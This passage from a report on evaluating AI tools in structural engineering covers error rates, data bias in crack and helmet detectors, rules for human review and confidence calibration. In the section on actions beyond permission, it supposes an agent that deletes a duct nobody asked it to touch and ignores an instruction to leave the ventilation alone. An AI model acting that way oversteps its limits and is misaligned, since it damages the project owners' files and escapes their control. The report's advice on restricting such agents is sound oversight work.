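*N* = ⌈(*b* − 2*c*)/*s*⌉ + 1

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With a margin of 5 centimetres and a maximum spacing of 15, a slab 325 centimetres wide needs 22 bars and one 350 centimetres wide needs 24. If an agent widens the slab but leaves the count at 22, the gaps grow to about 16.2 centimetres and the slab has 8 per cent fewer bars than it needs. The schedule may still show the correct product of 22 and the bar length, so a check of its arithmetic would pass.

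Of the values that should have changed, GPT-6 Astra updated 48 per cent correctly and left 18 per cent at their old figure. The other 34 per cent were wrong or missing. A reviewer can find the values left unchanged by comparing the old and new sheets and asking what should have changed. Wrong new values are harder to find this way because they look like deliberate revisions.

An overall similarity score would hide most of this. Copying the old sheet unchanged would have earned 64 points, more than GPT-6 Astra's 58, because most of the sheet should stay the same. A firm that tests a revision tool should score it only on the values that had to change, then check separately that it left everything else alone.

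Automatic checks may not eliminate these errors. In a small trial on eight pages, Zheng and colleagues gave the models a script that flagged faults such as duplicated lines and dimensions that did not match their drawn length. The script raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for rebuilding a page by 7.5 points but barely changed the scores of the two GPT-6 models, whose remaining errors were kinds it could not detect.

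The benchmark treats the designer's file as the correct answer and does not test structural adequacy or code compliance. A model could therefore earn full marks for reproducing a badly designed cap and lose marks for proposing a safe alternative layout. The benchmark also uses clean prints, so it gives no failure rate for the scanned and marked-up sheets that many offices keep for older structures.

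### Analysis models that run and are wrong

An analysis program calculates forces for whatever structure its input file describes. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* shows how often language models write files that describe the wrong structure. The researchers gave models written descriptions of 20 plane frames and asked for input files for three analysis programs, ten times for each combination of frame and program. They counted an attempt as correct only if the resulting force diagrams matched a reference solution.

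Of the files GPT-5.2 wrote for OpenSees, an open-source program, 51 per cent ran but only 18 per cent were correct, so about a third of all its attempts produced a wrong result that looked finished. In one, a beam crossed a bay that should have had fewer storeys. Gemini 3 Pro was correct 79 per cent of the time, and every one of its files that ran gave the right forces. An engineer would much prefer Gemini's failures, because a file that doesn't run gives no wrong forces to rely on.

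Both models scored zero with the commercial programs SAP2000 and ETABS. Many of the SAP2000 files failed over small details, such as GPT-5.2 naming a table "LOAD PATTERNS" instead of "LOAD PATTERN DEFINITIONS". The researchers' own system scored between 98 and 100 per cent across the three programs.

Three-dimensional frames were harder. In *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems*, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no correct SAP2000 model of any of ten buildings, while the researchers' system was correct in 90 per cent of attempts. When that system failed, it sometimes gave columns the properties of beams, left out loads or added loads that nobody had specified. These errors are more worrying than a misspelt table name because a missing load, for example, makes a beam appear to have more spare strength than it has.

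The comparison with general models is uneven. The researchers built their systems around the kinds of frame in the tests and included SAP2000's syntax in the instructions, whereas the general models received only a description of the building and a request for a file. The general models' scores of zero therefore partly reflect whether they remember the program's table names. Newer models have also replaced GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. The tests still give good reason to distrust a structural model that "ran without errors", and to compare the total applied load with a hand calculation before reading any other result.

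### Errors passed from one agent to the next

Systems that divide work among several agents can do better than a single model, but they still pass errors along. In *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced some failures to the step where they began. In one frame, the storeys were 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres high, so the third, fourth and fifth floors should have been at 12, 14 and 15 metres. The agent that placed the joints put these floors at 13, 16 and 18 metres. Any later agent that used those positions would have made the frame too tall.

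Geng and colleagues added checkpoints where ordinary code checks for duplicate joints, members that end in empty space and joints that connect to nothing. If a checkpoint finds a fault, the agents try again. This works well when two agents calculate the same geometry separately, because a mistake by one will usually make their results differ. It can't help if the first agent misreads a storey height and passes it to both, because their results will then match but be wrong.

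The checkpoints also run before the loads are added. In another failure, when one model did all the work, an agent left the distributed load off a beam whose geometry the earlier agents had defined correctly, so no geometric check would have caught the error. A firm that buys such a system should ask what each checkpoint compares, and add its own check after the last step that can change the answer.

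### Actions beyond the agent's permission

An agent can do anything its account allows, including things nobody asked for. If it is told to lengthen the clinic's beam without causing clashes, it might delete a duct that is in the way. An instruction not to touch the ventilation may not prevent this, because the model processes the instruction as text and may lose track of it during a long task. Denying the agent's account permission to edit ducts prevents the deletion whatever the model does.

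Anand and colleagues let their agents run any code, but protected the test by restricting which files the agents could access and withholding the test building while they worked. A firm can do much the same by giving an agent a copy of the beam drawings and no access to the rest of the project.

Benchmark scores provide almost no information about the risk that an agent will make unexpected changes to project files. Mankodiya and colleagues graded only the final findings, so an agent that altered an unrelated file would have lost no marks. A firm's own test should therefore compare the whole project folder before and after each run and count any unexpected change as an error, even if the requested drawing is correct.

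### Opinion surveys and incident reports

A survey of experts shows which risks worry them, but unlike a benchmark, it does not measure how often a tool fails. If 80 construction specialists rank "inaccurate output" as the greatest risk of AI, that can help a firm decide what to test first, especially if site managers name a failure that the designers had overlooked. The firm still would not know whether the output is wrong once in 20 uses or once in 2,000, and most respondents may never have used the tool in question. Their average score should not go into the occurrence column of a risk register as if it were a measured rate.

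Accident reports, court judgments and news stories come closer to showing real consequences. A single well-documented case can prove that a kind of failure occurs on live projects and show which checks missed it. However, an error reaches the public record only if somebody notices it, traces it to the tool and doesn't settle the matter privately. An engineer who corrects a wrong bar length before issuing the drawing has no reason to report it. A long period without published incidents could therefore mean that the tools are safe, that reviewers are catching the errors or that nobody has recognised them.

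### What a clean test can prove

A firm can learn more from its own test if it knows the right answers, and old revisions are a convenient source of them. It can give the tool the earlier sheet and the new dimensions, then compare the result with the sheet it eventually issued. The firm should check the issued sheets first, since they may contain mistakes.

Suppose the tool makes no errors in *n* cases. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

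*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a tool makes no errors in n test cases, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. For 300 cases the bound is about 1 per cent, because a tool with a higher error rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 300 without an error. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Clean cases | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors in 2,000 uses at that rate |
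|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 190 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 59 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

One error in 300 cases raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6 per cent, and two errors raise it to about 2.1 per cent. If the firm corrects the tool's instructions after an error, it needs new cases for the next test. A clean result on the same 300 would not count, because the firm has adjusted the tool to those cases.

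The cases must also be independent, and values from the same drawing may not be. If a test uses 300 bar lengths from 15 sheets, 20 to a sheet, one misread slab width could spoil all 20 values on a sheet. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of cases as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the total number of values, *m* is the number in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With *ρ* at 0.5, the 300 values are equivalent to about 29 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 per cent to roughly 10 per cent. The simplest remedy is to count each sheet as one case and mark it wrong if it contains any serious error.

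Repeated runs cause the same problem. Gemini 3 Pro's 79 per cent success rate with OpenSees corresponds to 158 correct files out of 200, with no wrong forces in any file that ran. The files describe only 20 frames, all rectangular and with the same pattern of loads. Counting each frame as one case, the formula gives a bound of about 14 per cent at best for wrong forces. Counting the 158 files instead would make the bound look like about 2 per cent. Repeating a case is still worth doing because it shows how much the tool varies between runs.

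Finally, the test cases must resemble the work the firm will use the tool for. If only 10 of the 300 revisions involve skewed members and the tool gets all 10 right, the upper bound on its error rate for skewed members is about 26 per cent. An office that mostly designs skewed bridges would have learned very little from the other 290 revisions.

A firm can therefore set an upper limit on the error rate before use when errors are easy to recognise and similar past cases are plentiful. For a sheet revision or a code lookup, 300 cases may be a few weeks' work. For a failure expected once in 10,000 uses, the firm would need about 30,000 error-free cases, more than any single design office is likely to have. It would then have to rely on limiting the consequences or on a separate check that doesn't use the tool.

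### Why an update reopens the question

The ceiling applies only to the version the firm tested, and a product's language models could change while its name, screens and price stay the same. Geng and colleagues kept the design and instructions of their system the same but changed its language models. The system was correct in 99 per cent of attempts with the original pair of models. When a single model replaced the pair, accuracy was 90, 79 or 69 per cent, depending on the model. The best of these three still fell to 40 per cent on one frame.

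A better model can also make different mistakes. In Zheng and colleagues' redesign tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol changed 40 per cent of the values correctly and GPT-6.1 Sol changed 49 per cent correctly. The share left at their old values fell from 34 to 19 per cent, but the share that was wrong or missing in some other way rose from 26 to 32 per cent. A reviewer who had learned to look for values the tool left unchanged would now need to recalculate more of those it did change.

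The firm should retest the tool whenever it gets a new model, new instructions from the supplier, a new document library or a new connection to other software. The retest can sometimes use fewer than 300 cases. If the error rate has jumped to 5 per cent, 60 fresh cases have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one error. They would probably miss a rise from 0.5 to 1 per cent, so they can't show that the rate is still below the original ceiling of 1 per cent.

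Before buying, the firm should ask whether it can stay on the version it tested and how much notice of a change it will get. If a supplier replaces its model every month and the test takes six weeks, the firm will never have an error rate for the version its engineers are using.

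## Bias in the data behind design, inspection and workforce tools

A firm can keep using the version of a tool it tested and still get poor results if its new jobs differ from those whose data was used to build the tool. Errors from data bias tend to go in one direction, so they add up instead of cancelling out. A tool that reads some cracks 0.2 millimetres too wide and others 0.2 millimetres too narrow will get the average for a bridge about right, but if it reads every crack in wet concrete 0.2 millimetres too narrow, a thousand more photographs of wet concrete won't correct the average.

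### Wrong readings and unfair treatment

"Bias" can also mean that a tool leads a firm to treat people unfairly, which is a separate problem from technical error. A tool that misses cracks in brickwork makes a technical error but doesn't disadvantage one worker relative to another. Lateness-prediction software may be right that a plasterer who takes his daughter to school will arrive late on Mondays. If a contractor then cuts his shifts for the whole week, it may still be treating him unfairly, and more accurate predictions wouldn't help him.

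One tool can have both problems. Suppose a camera wrongly reports a missing helmet in 1 per cent of checks by day and 6 per cent at night, and checks each worker 50 times a month. On average, a day worker will get one false report every two months and a night worker will get six. If most of the night crew come from an agency and the contractor uses the reports to decide whom to keep, agency workers will lose their jobs because of poor lighting. Brighter lamps might correct the technical error, but the contractor would still have to decide whether camera reports are a fair basis for dismissing anyone.

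### Old designs and other countries' codes

The Institution of Structural Engineers warns that a tool is unlikely to produce low-carbon designs if most of the structural elements in its data have a high carbon footprint. Suppose a tool was trained on data from 500 office buildings whose engineers mostly chose floor slabs 300 millimetres thick where 250 would have been enough. It will probably suggest 300 for the next office, which adds 500 cubic metres of concrete over 10,000 square metres of floor. A reviewer who only checks the slab against the code will approve it because it is strong enough. A firm using the tool could find the bias by comparing the suggested design's concrete per square metre with that of an efficient recent design.

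Language models can have a similar problem with building codes. A new edition starts with almost none of the textbooks, worked examples and forum answers that an established edition has accumulated over decades. When UK practice moves to the second generation of Eurocodes in 2028, a model may have learned from far more text about the edition it should no longer use. A question about concrete cover that doesn't name a country may also get an answer based on American codes. Engineering X's *Harnessing AI for a safer world* warns that training data may be geographically biased and poorly adapted to the region where people use a tool, especially where little data exists. It gives no error rate, but a firm can measure one for its own tool by asking the same 50 questions under each code and edition the firm uses.

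Ratings also depend on the country that produced them. *Inspect Any Crack* (Rostami, Chen and Hosseini, 2026) reports that US guidance classes a crack 0.4 millimetres wide as fine, but the thresholds in Ontario's inspection manual put it in the next class up. A model trained on American ratings could therefore measure the crack accurately and still rate it too low for Ontario. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority* (2026) describes a model built on 10,789 records of Japanese highway bridge inspections and cautions that it may not suit tunnels, retaining walls or other countries' inspection standards.

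### Photographs of roads in good light

Researchers often train damage detectors on whatever photographs are publicly available, and many of those show roads. *StructDamage* (2026) merges 32 public image collections. Before its categories were balanced, more than 50,000 images showed road damage, while few showed historic buildings. Seven of the collections come from China and four from Germany, and only one is listed under an African country, Nigeria.

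Cleaning the data can make it less representative. StructDamage excludes images with poor visibility or inadequate lighting. Farronato, Avogaro and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, discarded blurred and badly exposed frames from a collection of 12,896 images, mostly of European bridges. This was reasonable, because nobody can reliably outline a crack in an almost black photograph, but an inspector who works under bridges will take many dark photographs. Farronato and colleagues also left out frames without defects, although much of what an inspector photographs is sound concrete.

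Wang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Damage Detection from Low-Light UAV Imagery via Degradation-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Enhancement*, measured how darkness affects software that detects bridge damage. They trained five detectors on drone photographs of seven bridges in normal light, then tested them on 482 photographs of other spans or sections, both as taken and artificially darkened. Their main score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a detector finds more real defects with fewer false ones. The best detector in normal light fell from 0.77 to 0.31 on the darkened images, while a smaller one fell from 0.57 to 0.33 and so overtook it. Using software to brighten the darkened images before detection raised the larger detector's score to 0.49, still far below 0.77. Real darkness may affect the detectors differently from simulated darkness, but a county could easily repeat the comparison under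 its own bridges.

The distance to the camera can cause an equally one-sided error. Rostami and colleagues photographed a crack 1.5 millimetres wide from eleven distances. Their system measured it almost exactly from up to 30 centimetres away, but every reading from further away was too wide, such as 2.02 millimetres from 40 centimetres and 6.06 from 120. This result comes from a single crack, but the cause is clear enough to act on, because each pixel covers more concrete as the camera moves back. The researchers recommend that a pixel cover no more than 0.08 millimetres, which a drone can achieve from further away with a longer lens. A firm could write that limit into the decision scope.

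### Crack detectors on unfamiliar structures

In *dacl1k*, Flotzinger, Rösch and colleagues (2023) tested models trained on public images against 1,474 photographs from real building inspections. A model trained on one public set of bridge images labelled 70.6 per cent of that set's test images entirely correctly, but only 16.9 per cent of the inspection test images. It detected cracks in 15 per cent of those that had them. Unfamiliar structures explain only part of the fall in accuracy, because a model trained on the inspection photographs still labelled only 23.3 per cent entirely correctly. Inspection photographs are also harder to label, and the models were small by today's standards.

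*Deep Learning for Crack Detection* (2025), a review with its own experiments, separates the two effects better by keeping the test images the same. It measures accuracy by intersection over union, which is the area that both the model and the experts marked as crack divided by the area that either marked. On laser images of highways in the US state of Georgia, the ResUNet model scored 0.70 after training on other images from the same survey, but 0.28 after training only on other collections. The version trained on other collections still found about 73 per cent of the crack area, but about 70 per cent of what it marked was not crack, so an inspector would have spent much of the time checking sound road surface.

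Adding the survey's own training images to the other collections raised the score back to 0.67. A supplier may therefore be able to correct much of the bias with images from the customer's structures. The customer would then have to keep some structures out of those images for the test.

How well a crack detector works on new images also depends on which image set it was trained on and which it is tested on. In *CrackSegFlow* (2026), a model trained on one set scored 18.5 per cent on a second set with thinner cracks, while a model trained on a third set scored 64.0 per cent on the first. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of real cracks found with the share of marked cracks that are real. *KrakN* (2020) reported that a classifier's accuracy fell from 99 to 77 per cent when it was moved to a set with cracks under 0.2 millimetres wide. A supplier's claim that its model "works on new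 structures" is therefore of little use unless the supplier specifies which structures.

A model can score higher on new images than on test images from the collections it was trained on. Rostami and colleagues trained their main model on more than 20 collections. Its F1 score was 62.5 per cent on test images from those collections and averaged 69.9 per cent on three unseen sets, which may have been easier. A firm therefore can't estimate its own results by subtracting a fixed amount from the supplier's figure.

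### Helmets, crowds and machinery

Detectors for protective equipment have similar weaknesses. *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (2026) reports that studies consistently find them less accurate when the light varies, objects block the view or workers stand close together. A detector tested at a quiet gate in the morning will probably perform worse around a crowded concrete pour at dusk.

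*Vision-enabled detection of safety helmet compliance in construction zones* (2026) describes trials of a helmet detector on civil, building and electrical sites, where workers with and without helmets moved in groups. These are sensible test conditions. The paper shows photographs of detected helmets, but a contractor would also need to know how many bare heads and how many helmets the detector missed at each site.

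A detector can also learn the wrong rule from its data. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) links false alarms about people being struck by machinery to models relying on which objects usually appear together, even when the objects' positions show no danger. For example, if most training photographs of a worker near an excavator show a dangerous situation, a model may raise an alarm even when the two are 30 metres apart. The model would then produce more false reports about groundworkers than about electricians, simply because groundworkers work around excavators.

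A detector tested under different conditions of light, crowding and machinery may still work less well for some workers, such as those who wear a head covering under their helmet or a subcontractor's crew in dark blue helmets. The contractor can check by staging the same movements with different workers and helmets, then comparing the false reports and misses.

### Accident reports, winning bids and difficult jobs

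A model trained on a firm's records learns from what people wrote down. The firm can often predict the direction of the bias in these records easily, but it has to measure the size. The cases in *Responsible AI in structural engineering* (Plevris and Hosamo, 2025), including a biased model of earthquake risk, are openly fictional. They help a firm think about what could go wrong but can't show how often it does. The figures in the following examples are also hypothetical.

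Suppose two sites each have 20 minor injuries in a year. Permanent staff at the first site report 18 of them, while workers at the second, who are on daily contracts and fear losing work, report 6. A model trained on these reports will rate the second site as three times safer, and the contractor may send its safety adviser to the first. Records of hospital visits or first-aid supplies could reveal the difference, because they don't depend entirely on workers' willingness to report injuries.

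Contractors' cost records are incomplete because contractors lose most of the jobs they bid for. Suppose three firms estimate the cost of a £10 million job at £9 million, £10 million and £11 million, and the lowest bid wins. A tool trained only on winning prices will learn that such a job costs £9 million, and a contractor that relies on it could lose £1 million. Training on final costs would correct the error in this example. But a contractor has final costs only for the jobs it won, so the tool may still be unreliable for the kinds of work the contractor usually loses.

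Performance scores can be misleading when some crews get the hard jobs. Two crews each complete 100 jobs.

| Crew | Easy jobs on time | Hard jobs on time | All jobs on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 of 90 (90%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 86% |
| B | 10 of 10 (100%) | 54 of 90 (60%) | 64% |

Crew B does better on both easy and hard jobs, but its overall score is 22 points lower because a supervisor gave it most of the hard ones. Software that ranks the crews by the last column would penalize B for being trusted with hard jobs. If the software also profiles individual workers, it will be high-risk under EU law. The contractor can correct the comparison by scoring easy and hard jobs separately, but only if someone recorded which jobs were hard.

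### What an average of 94.3 per cent hides

Suppose a supplier tests a crack detector on 900 images of concrete and 100 of masonry. It is right on 97 per cent of the concrete images and 70 per cent of the masonry ones:

(900 × 0.97 + 100 × 0.70) ÷ 1,000 = 94.3 per cent

The supplier can truthfully advertise 94.3 per cent accuracy, but masonry accounts for 30 of the 57 errors and only 10 per cent of the images. A council whose buildings are 60 per cent masonry should expect about 81 per cent accuracy if its photographs have a similar mix.

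To find this problem, the council needs a separate error rate for each material, lighting condition or other group that might matter, and the number of images each rate is based on. If the tool is right on 70 of 100 masonry images, its true accuracy for masonry probably lies between about 60 and 79 per cent, but if it is right on 7 of 10, the range widens to about 35 to 93 per cent.

Each group also needs separate rates for missed cracks and false alarms. If only 5 of the 100 masonry images showed a crack, a tool that labelled every image "no crack" would be 95 per cent accurate and miss all 5.

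An average score can hide large differences in performance, as results from Rostami and colleagues show. They trained four sizes of the same model on the same images and tested them on three unseen sets. The table gives the F1 scores in per cent.

| Model size | Roads | Facades | Concrete | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 67.8 | 67.5 | 74.5 | 69.9 |
| Small | 70.5 | 64.8 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Base Plus | 62.4 | 75.0 | 71.1 | 69.5 |
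| Large | 72.5 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 71.0 |

The averages of the three smaller models are within 0.6 points of each other, but Base Plus is about 10 points better than Small on facades and 8 points worse on roads. A facade surveyor and a highway authority should therefore choose different models, which the averages in the last column don't show.

### Keeping whole projects out of the training data

Subgroup rates can still overstate a model's performance if the test images resemble the training images too closely. An inspector who walks around a bridge pier may take 40 overlapping photographs. If a supplier assigns images to training and testing at random, the model may be trained on photograph 17 and tested on photograph 18. It could do well because it has learned the stains on that pier, which won't help it on another bridge.

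*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) examined this effect in photographs taken from cars. When the researchers deliberately let test images leak into the training data, detection scores rose by more than 12 per cent at each of the first two steps. The cause is the same for bridges, though the size of the effect may differ.

The remedy is to hold out whole projects, so that every photograph of a given bridge is used either for training or for testing. Researchers do this to varying degrees. Wang and colleagues separated bridge spans or sections of route, while Farronato and colleagues separated inspection batches, so the same bridge could appear in both the training and test sets but the same spot could not. Both methods are much better than a random split, but neither fully tests how a tool would perform in a county whose bridges were not in the training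 data. For StructDamage, the researchers removed near-duplicate images before dividing the rest, but two different photographs of the same wall could still end up in different sets.

*BRIGHT* (2025) trained and tested models to recognise damaged buildings in images taken before and after disasters. With a standard split between training and test data, the models typically scored between 48 and 52 per cent for overlap with the correct areas. When the test used disasters that were absent from the training data, the average fell below 40 per cent. Adding a small number of labelled samples from the new disaster improved every model, and the best one rose from 39 to 43 per cent.

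### Inspectors who look only where the tool points

A tool can also create bias in the records that will later train it. Suppose a tower block has 1,000 panels, 20 of them loose. The tool flags 100 panels, including 12 of the loose ones, and the surveyor checks only those. The report lists 12 loose panels, all found by the tool, so its detection rate appears to be 100 per cent when it is 60 per cent. If the supplier then retrains the model on the report, the 8 missed panels will be labelled as sound, and the next version may be even more likely to miss panels like them.

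More inspection can also distort the records. If a safety model ranks one site as the most dangerous and an adviser therefore visits it every week, that site will have more hazard reports because the adviser is there to write them. Those reports then seem to confirm the ranking. A crew's low score can persist in a similar way if it leads a supervisor to give the crew the jobs nobody else wants.

The surveyor can break the loop by checking some unmarked panels chosen at random. If 8 of the 900 unmarked panels are loose, a random check of 100 has about a 61 per cent chance of finding at least one, and a check of 300 has about a 96 per cent chance. If the larger check finds 3, the surveyor can estimate that about 9 of the unmarked panels are loose and that the tool found about 57 per cent of all the loose panels. This estimate is rough, but much closer to the truth than 100 per cent. The records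 should also distinguish "inspected and sound" from "not inspected", so that nobody later trains a model on uninspected panels.

### Supplier disclosure or a local test

A surveying firm that follows the RICS standard will ask an AI tool's supplier about the training data, but the supplier may not answer. Buyers and suppliers can reasonably disagree about whether this matters. A supplier might argue that customers should judge the tool by its results, while a buyer might reply that customers can't test for weaknesses they have no reason to suspect.

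If the supplier discloses a list of its training images and the list contains no masonry, the council knows before any trial that it needs to test masonry or exclude it. Disclosure also helps the council avoid testing the tool on public images that the supplier has already used for training. But the council can't predict from a list of images how well a model will do. Rostami and colleagues' four models were trained on the same crack images, yet their scores on facades ranged from 64.8 to 75.0 per cent.

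A local test measures the results that matter to the buyer and works even if the supplier reveals nothing. The council should choose the images by group, for example 100 each of dry concrete, wet concrete and masonry, because a random sample of 300 might include only a few wet walls. Thirty masonry images would almost certainly expose a fall from 97 to 70 per cent, but the council would need roughly 750 images of each material to reliably distinguish 97 from 94 per cent.

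A local test still can't reveal problems in conditions it leaves out, such as fire damage. The council also won't learn why the tool fails on masonry, so it can't tell whether stone will cause the same problem as brick.

Local testing has a more serious weakness when the answers used to check the tool come from biased records. An experienced inspector can establish whether a wall is cracked without relying on the tool's training data. But if workers at one site are afraid to report accidents, a model that predicts few accidents there will look accurate when the contractor tests it against its own accident reports. The same can happen with crew scores if the contractor checks them against supervisors' past ratings.

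A buyer can detect much of the bias in a crack detector without seeing the training data if it has enough photographs of each kind of structure and someone has inspected them independently. For software that scores crews or predicts accidents, the buyer also needs the supplier to disclose which records the model learned from and what counts as good performance. *ResiliFlow* (2026), which covers road inspection among other uses, combines records of the training data with independent tests, on the grounds that high benchmark scores do not show that a system will operate safely in a new city.

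A buyer may still be liable even if the supplier discloses nothing about the tool's data. Sawhney, Hill and colleagues, writing for RICS, warn that bias, such as misidentified photographs, exposes construction firms to claims, and that the industry still lacks settled rules on who is responsible when AI fails. If a supplier refuses to disclose what its crew scores are based on, the contractor should not use them to allocate work, because it would struggle to explain to a steel fixer why he lost his shifts.

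## Setting the point at which a person must step in

A tool that rates dry concrete accurately but wet masonry badly can still be useful if a person rates the masonry instead. The county using it has to decide in advance which ratings an inspector must review. If the county waits until the ratings arrive, a busy inspector will decide photograph by photograph which ones to review, and will probably review fewer as the deadline gets closer.

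### Four rules for human review

A supplier that promises "human review" could mean any of four rules.

| Rule | Trigger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Review every output | None, because a person sees them all | An engineer checks every beam size a tool proposes for a hospital before anyone uses it |
| Refer when confidence is low | The tool's uncertainty about one output | A tool gives a crack a 55 per cent chance of being minor and a 45 per cent chance of being severe, so an inspector rates it |
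| Refer cases outside the tested scope | A fact about the case, whatever the tool's confidence | A tool tested on concrete decks receives a photograph of a brick arch, so an inspector rates it |
| Stop the tool | A pattern of errors, one very serious error or an untested update | A surveying firm withdraws its loose-panel detector from all jobs after it misses a panel above a school entrance |

Referral on low confidence would not protect the brick arch. A model trained only on concrete may rate the arch "minor" with 98 per cent confidence, because nothing in its training taught it to treat brick differently. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, uses "novelty rejection" for the referral of cases unlike the training data and "ambiguity rejection" for the referral of doubtful cases. It explains that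 more training data may not make doubtful cases any clearer. A photograph shows how wide a crack is but not how deep it goes, so an inspector may have to visit the bridge however many photographs the supplier adds to the training data.

A scope check can run before the tool produces anything. The county's bridge register already lists the material of each deck, so a simple filter could send any deck that isn't concrete to an inspector. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a separate filter works with any model and makes the reason for each referral clear. But it catches only the differences that somebody has recorded, and the register won't show that a lorry fire blackened a concrete deck last week.

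Referring low-confidence results and out-of-scope photographs to a person does not deal with a tool that has become worse overall. For example, an update might make the model slightly underestimate the width of every crack. Its confidence could stay high and every photograph could be within scope, so the county would catch the problem only if it counted errors over time and had a rule for when to stop using the tool.

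### When a review is worth its cost

An engineer's check costs money every time, but it saves money only when the output is wrong and the engineer notices. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *L* the loss if the error gets through, *r* the share of errors a reviewer catches and *c* the cost of a review. On average, a review saves *p* × *r* × *L*, so it pays for itself when:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/(*rL*)

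Suppose a tool reads the dimensions of precast concrete stairs from drawings and passes them to the factory. A wrong dimension costs £40,000 once the stairs reach the site. A check costs £80 and catches 70 per cent of errors. The threshold is an error rate of 80/(0.7 × 40,000), or about 0.29 per cent, so a check saves money on average if more than 1 output in 350 is wrong.

By the 3/*n* rule, the firm would need roughly 1,050 error-free cases to show that the tool's error rate is below this threshold, though that number depends heavily on the loss.

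| Loss if the error gets through | Error rate above which review pays | Error-free cases needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| £300 | 38% | 7 |
| £40,000 | 0.29% | About 1,050 |
| £2 million | 0.006% | About 52,000 |

Requiring 1,050 cases means that a person keeps checking the tool's work until there is strong evidence that it is reliable. A firm that only wanted the lowest average cost could use its best estimate of *p* instead. One standard estimate, (errors + 1)/(cases + 2), gives 0.33 per cent after 300 clean cases, which is close to break-even. The stricter test is still sensible for stairs, because an unnecessary check wastes £80 and a missed error costs 500 times as much.

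If reviewers catch only 10 per cent of errors, the formula gives a higher threshold of 2 per cent, so the firm would review fewer outputs, although it would usually do better to improve the reviews. The formula also leaves out the errors reviewers introduce by changing a dimension that was right. If that happens in 1 review in 1,000 and each error costs the same £40,000, it adds about £40 to the average cost of a review and raises the threshold to 0.43 per cent.

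The firm gains most when it can tell which outputs are risky. Suppose 900 of 1,000 dimensions come from clean digital drawings, where the tool is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, and 100 come from old scans, where it is wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. If the firm knew only the average error rate of 1 per cent, it would review everything, which would cost £80,000 and prevent £280,000 of losses on average. Reviewing only the scans would cost £8,000 and prevent about £255,000 of losses, leaving the firm roughly £47,000 better off than if it reviewed everything.

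### Chow's rule and the reject option

Computer scientists have studied this problem since 1970, when C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that, under his rule, a model should answer a yes-or-no question only if one option has a probability above 1 − *c*, where *c* is the penalty for declining as a fraction of the penalty for an error. If declining carries a fifth of the penalty for an error, the model needs a probability above 80 per cent.

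The difference between a probability of 88 and 96 per cent doesn't matter, because the model should answer in both cases. A supplier therefore doesn't have to make its tool's probabilities accurate across the whole range, provided they fall on the correct side of the threshold.

Chow's basic rule treats all errors as equally costly, which is rarely true in inspection. Suppose a missed crack costs £40,000, a false alarm costs £500 and an inspector who is always right costs £80. The county should accept "no crack" only if the chance of a crack is below 80/40,000, or 0.2 per cent. It can accept "crack" if the chance of a false alarm is below 80/500, or 16 per cent. An inspector should see everything in between. A single rule such as "review anything below 90 per cent confidence" would miss far too many cracks and send the inspector some crack reports that cost less to accept than to check.

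Chow's rule guarantees the lowest average cost only if the probabilities are exactly right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact probabilities impossible in practice and describes methods that limit the share of cases a model may decline. A limit suits a county whose inspector has time for 100 photographs a day. But if 130 photographs exceed the threshold one day, the 30 the inspector can't get to should wait. Releasing them without review would make the threshold depend on the inspector's available time.

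### Why a language model's stated confidence may not supply *p*

If a firm works out *p* by asking a language model how sure it is of each stair dimension, the firm is relying on more generated text. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), training teaches a model how people talk when they feel sure, but not how often those people are correct.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models gave their answers an 88 per cent chance of being right, but only 79 per cent were. In the hardest version of one task, predicting a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34.2 per cent and the true probability was 9.6 per cent. When the prediction only had to be within 20 years, they were underconfident,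 with average confidence of 80.5 per cent and a true probability of 92.0 per cent. This is especially bad for deciding when to refer a case to a person, because the models are most overconfident on the hard cases, which most need human review.

The five models marketed as reasoning models were much better at estimating their own accuracy. On the same task, their average confidence was 53.5 per cent and their average score 54.2 per cent, compared with 66.5 and 52.8 per cent for the other six. However, about 61 per cent of the reasoning models' confidence figures, and 91 per cent of the others', were multiples of 5. For the stairs, the firm needs to know whether an output has more than a 99.71 per cent chance of being right, and it can't tell this from a model whose confidence figures jump from 95 to 100 per cent.

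Newer models also vary widely. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated a Brier score for each model:

*Brier score = average of (stated probability − result)²*

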